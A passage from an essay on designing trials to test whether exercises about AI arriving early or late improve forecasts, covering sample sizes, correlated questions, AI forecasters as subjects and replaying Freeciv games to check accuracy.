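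The number of people a trial needs depends on how large an effect the organiser wants to detect. In the Good Judgment Project's first year, training improved the scores of people working alone by nearly half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals differ. A trial would need about 75 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large, or about 300 in each for an effect half the size. LEAP's 339 experts could fill four groups of 75, and its 1,400 members of the public could fill four groups of 300.

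Adding participants doesn't make up for having too few independent questions. If one breakthrough lifts every AI benchmark in 2027, all 30 AI questions may resolve "yes" together, and the people who listed accelerating events will score better whether or not their reasoning was good. A chip shortage that slows every benchmark would favour the people who listed delays in the same way. The organiser can limit the problem by asking about AI's effects on robot sales, electricity use, court rulings and wages as well as test scores, because these depend on different things. Repeating the trial in several different years would be better still.

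Even a clear result on two-year questions would not show whether the exercise improves forecasts of AI arriving in, say, 2040. In the XPT, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to their views on long-term risks, so an exercise that improves one kind of forecast may not improve the other. The organiser can at least ask all four groups for a full AI timeline before and after the exercise. If the two-sided exercise improved short-term scores and moved the dates, that would be some reason to trust the new dates, though a much weaker one than checking them against AI's actual arrival.

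### Trials with AI forecasters

AI forecasting systems could take part in such a trial at far lower cost than people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap was about 20 points in spring 2025.

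An AI forecaster can answer the same question a hundred times with no memory of having seen it, whereas a person who has imagined AI arriving early can't undo that before forecasting again. The organiser can give one copy of the AI a list of delays, another a list of accelerating events and a third nothing, and know that all three started out identical. The organiser could also use questions that have already closed, as long as the AI's training data ended before the answers were known and it can't look them up.

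AI forecasters, like human ones, have underestimated AI. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. AI forecasters are therefore reasonable subjects for an exercise about neglected accelerating events. The trial should include several different models, since forecasts from copies of one model are not independent. It should also test more than one wording of each exercise, because a model may respond to a word in its instructions rather than to the events on the list.

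Some exercises may be harder for AI systems than ordinary forecasting. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, the kind that slow and fast scenarios rely on. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still worse at conditional questions than the best superforecasters, and they were preparing a new test.

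For this work the institute uses *Freeciv*, a computer game based on *Civilization* in which players build societies over thousands of years. Researchers can replay a saved game many times from the same point to see how often each outcome occurs, or change one thing to see what difference it makes. They could test timeline exercises in the same way. An AI forecaster could estimate the chance that a player will discover a certain technology within 50 turns, then do an early-arrival exercise and estimate it again. If the player discovered it in 80 out of 1,000 replays, the true chance would be about 8%, so raising a forecast from 2.3% to 10% would have made it more accurate. Researchers can't check a forecast about the 2025 Olympiad this way because they can't replay the years before it. However, *Freeciv*'s designers decided in advance which technologies exist and what each one requires, so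 researchers can't use the game to test how well an exercise prepares forecasters for a discovery that nobody has thought of.
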